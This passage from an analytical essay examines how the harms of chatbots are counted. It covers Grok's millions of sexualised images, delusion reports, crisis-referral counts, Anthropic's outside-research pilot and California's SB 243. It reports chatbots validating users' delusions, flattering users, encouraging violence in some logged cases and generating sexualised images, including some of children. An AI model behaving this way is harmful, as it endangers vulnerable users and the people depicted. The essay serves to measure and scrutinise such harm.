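More careful estimates took about three weeks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images made by Grok. The Decoder reports that the group's AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as probably showing children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including roughly 23,000 of children. Sampling error alone could put the figure for children between about 19,000 and 28,000, and classifier mistakes could move it further. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

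Grok was granting these requests, so people did not bother to disguise them. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, collected 1,625 abusive requests on 7 January. About 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. Because the Centre had selected abusive requests, these figures describe the abuse but not how common it was.

X restricted the feature on 8 January, eight days after the first outside count, and tightened the restrictions after authorities in several countries had intervened. The problem had been obvious for a week before the first restrictions, so faster statistics would have made little difference. People also made such images with Grok's separate app, but it didn't post them on X, so nobody outside the company could count them.

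| Harm | Who noticed early | What the aggregate data added |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Researchers using surveys, and users who emailed OpenAI (March 2025) | An estimate of scale in October 2025 |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | OpenAI staff before the release, users immediately after it | A misleading sign of success |
| Sexualised images | People who could see them on X (late December 2025) | A rough outside count by 31 December, and estimates of scale in January |

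These three became public scandals, so they are not a fair sample. If a company noticed a harm in its own data and quietly stopped it, there would be no scandal. Anthropic chose to describe one such success, the spam network, and other companies may have had successes they never mentioned.

### Reports from users and their families

Comparison with the CDC's weekly figures exposed the errors in Google Flu Trends. No similar count exists of people harmed by chatbots. For delusions, the closest equivalent is a collection of reports from the Human Line Project, a support group that invited people to describe harm to themselves or someone they knew.

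*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, sent between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected, and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Raters with clinical experience identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

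Morrin and colleagues stress that their figures say nothing about how common such harm is, because the people who wrote in had chosen to. They also couldn't verify anyone's diagnosis. The raters themselves agreed on whether a report described delusions only 71% of the time before a third rater settled the disagreements. A company could hardly expect its classifier to agree with the raters more often than they agreed with one another. (Two of the researchers have received funding from OpenAI for other work, and one runs the support group.)

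The reports still provide a useful check on the earlier argument that people with delusions may not type anything that reveals a problem. Relatives and others were 38 percentage points more likely than the people affected to mention a loss of insight, which supports that argument. However, relatives may also be more likely to write in about severe cases, which could explain part of the gap.

In most of the 86 reports with a date, the reported harm began between April and September 2025, and the sharp increase in Anthropic's ratings data came in the middle of that period. The match is suggestive because most of the reports concerned ChatGPT, while the ratings concerned Claude. But ChatGPT's flattering update can't directly explain a rise on Claude. Growing use or greater openness might explain both, and people who wrote to a new support group in late 2025 were perhaps more likely to have had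 a recent experience.

### Other possible benchmarks

AI incident databases cover every company, but they mostly collect events that someone has already reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs one. Its entry on Grok, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), is dated 23 January, one day after the New York Times published its estimate. The entry's AI-written summary calls all 3 million images non-consensual, although the count it seems to rely on covered sexualised images in general. An entry can also represent one victim or millions of images, so counting entries would be a poor way to measure the amount of harm.

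Crisis lines are arguably a more independent source, because they hear from people whichever chatbot they use. Their counts would help only if staff routinely asked whether a chatbot had played a part. Changes to the chatbots could also affect the counts. In 2025 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's referrals to crisis lines, and if other companies did the same, calls that mentioned chatbots could rise because the safeguards were working.

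A company could survey users directly about their wellbeing and link the answers to their conversations to check how often a classifier is right. The main difficulty is that few users are flagged. A survey of 10,000 random users would include only about seven of the 0.07% whom OpenAI's classifier flags for possible psychosis or mania. A better approach would be to invite several hundred flagged users and a much larger group of others, with their consent, and have clinicians interview both groups. Interviews with the flagged users would show how many flags are false. Finding the cases the classifier misses would be much harder, because they would be scattered among a huge number of unflagged users.

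Researchers can also ask people for their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded both sides of participants' conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to outside help 56.4% of the time. When they expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. Many of the participants had discussed harming themselves or others, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary users. But the rates don't depend on a company's choice of categories, and researchers can check each label against the text.

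Google searches about the harms of AI are an attractive benchmark because they can come from users of any chatbot, even an open-weight model on their own computer, and from users' relatives. A man who thinks a chatbot has chosen him for a mission won't look up delusions, but his wife might search for "husband thinks chatbot is alive". Her search would strengthen the signal, as a father's does when he looks up his daughter's fever.

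But all the weaknesses of search data would still apply. Few people would type those exact words, so Google Trends might show only zeros. Many searches for a simpler phrase such as "AI psychosis" would come from people who had just read about it in the news, as happened with "swine flu" in 2009.

Comparing places would again be more reliable than comparing weeks. If a company released a feature in one country three months before releasing it in another, an analyst could check whether searches by worried relatives rose first in the first country. The comparison would work only if news about the feature reached both countries equally and the feature harmed enough people to produce a detectable rise in searches.

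### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Researchers can use a benchmark to show that a company's figure is wrong, but they often need a figure on something the company hasn't measured. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' questions rather than researchers'. Tamkin and colleagues had already pointed out that competition discourages companies from releasing such data, because rivals could use it to learn about their customers.

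In the spring 2026 pilot, which was meant to address this, Anthropic worked with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. It chose them for their expertise, but also because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with an unfinished programme. Anthropic paid for the analyses.

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no other say over the findings, and the groups could publish results that embarrassed it. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described its methods.

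The limits on what the groups could see were more important. Anthropic checked every cluster before sharing it, and changed or removed a few. It says it passed on most clusters describing misuse but held back details of how users had got around its safeguards.

| Group | Clusters changed or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

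The Oxford figures leave out the facet that Anthropic withheld entirely. Anthropic gave the groups brief reasons for each change, but its own staff made the final decision on what to share.

Leaving out 4% of conversations would hardly affect a study of how people use Claude at work, but it could matter a great deal in a study of misuse, because the withheld clusters described people defeating Anthropic's safeguards. Publishing a working method of evasion would be irresponsible, but Anthropic could publish how many conversations involved each type. An independent auditor could also read the withheld clusters under a confidentiality agreement.

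None of the three groups set out to look for harm. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations but set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters. This is compatible with the disempowerment study, which was a search for rare cases. The Oxford group studied people's feelings and found, in early results, that users were more positive when Claude was warmer.

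METR came closest to testing its measurements against an outside benchmark. It used Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and the estimates correlated with times recorded in an earlier study of developers. A study of dependence or delusions would need a similar check against clinicians' assessments.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, partly because staff had to review so much by hand. The groups began work in February and had about 60 days to analyse their results after receiving them. A process like that can test whether a company's earlier figures are credible, but it is too slow to catch a fraud that doubles every month.

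### Legal duties to report counts

A company can end a voluntary programme whenever it likes, so some lawmakers have made certain counts compulsory. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, which they must measure using evidence-based methods. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them online.

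The number of referrals will be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 have serious suicidal thoughts during the year. One shows a helpline number whenever anyone mentions feeling hopeless, and makes 200,000 referrals. The other shows it only when someone describes an explicit suicide plan, and makes 900. The first company's users would seem to be in far greater danger, although both groups are equally at risk. If the second company adopted the first's policy, its count would rise more than 200-fold with no change in its users.

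The descriptions of each company's methods should help readers avoid some of these mistakes. The reports would be more informative if they also gave the number of people referred, the number of active users and the results of tests for missed cases. Without these figures, readers could not tell whether a company reported fewer referrals because fewer people were suicidal or because its system had failed to recognise them.

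A duty to report can also influence what a company looks for. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and child exploitation was one of the few things OpenAI's investigators were searching for in early 2025. Under SB 243, operators of companion chatbots will have a similar reason to look for suicidal thoughts. SB 243 does not require a count of delusions, the subject of the strange emails to Altman in March 2025.
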